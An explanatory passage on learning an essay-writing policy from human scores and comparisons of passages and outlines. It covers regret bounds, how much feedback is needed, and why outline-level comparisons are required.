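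After K essays, the total regret is of order √K. The regret from each passage adds up instead of multiplying, even though a bad passage affects everything after it. Regret is measured against the best essay-writing policy that uses the same set of goals, so if the goals are poor, the agent can match this benchmark and still write poor essays. The result assumes that the scores are correct, every goal is achievable, and each essay starts from a blank page, so no mistake carries over to the next one.

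The method limits the length of each passage people judge, but not the number of passages. A reader still scores ten passages per essay, or 100,000 passages for 10,000 essays. The regret bound also has a separate term for every distinct sub-task. This works well for a robot in a maze with many identical rooms, where practice in one room helps in all of them, but badly for essays, because almost every half-written essay is a new situation.

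Scores have an advantage over comparisons here. If the reader only compares passages, the agent can learn how best to write each argument but not which arguments to make. For example, the reader may choose between two passages about cost, and between two about fairness, without revealing whether the essay should discuss cost or fairness. Yan and Lipton prove that in some cases no number of such comparisons is enough, so the reader must also compare outlines.

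An outline is hard to judge without knowing how well the agent will carry it out. The reader can either keep track of the agent's current writing ability or imagine that it will write every passage perfectly. Imagining perfect passages is easier, but it misleads the agent while its writing is still poor. The part of the error that depends on passage comparisons then shrinks with the fourth root of their number instead of the square root. Leaving out constants, reducing that part to 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons if the reader imagines perfect writing and 100 if the reader keeps track of the agent's current ability.
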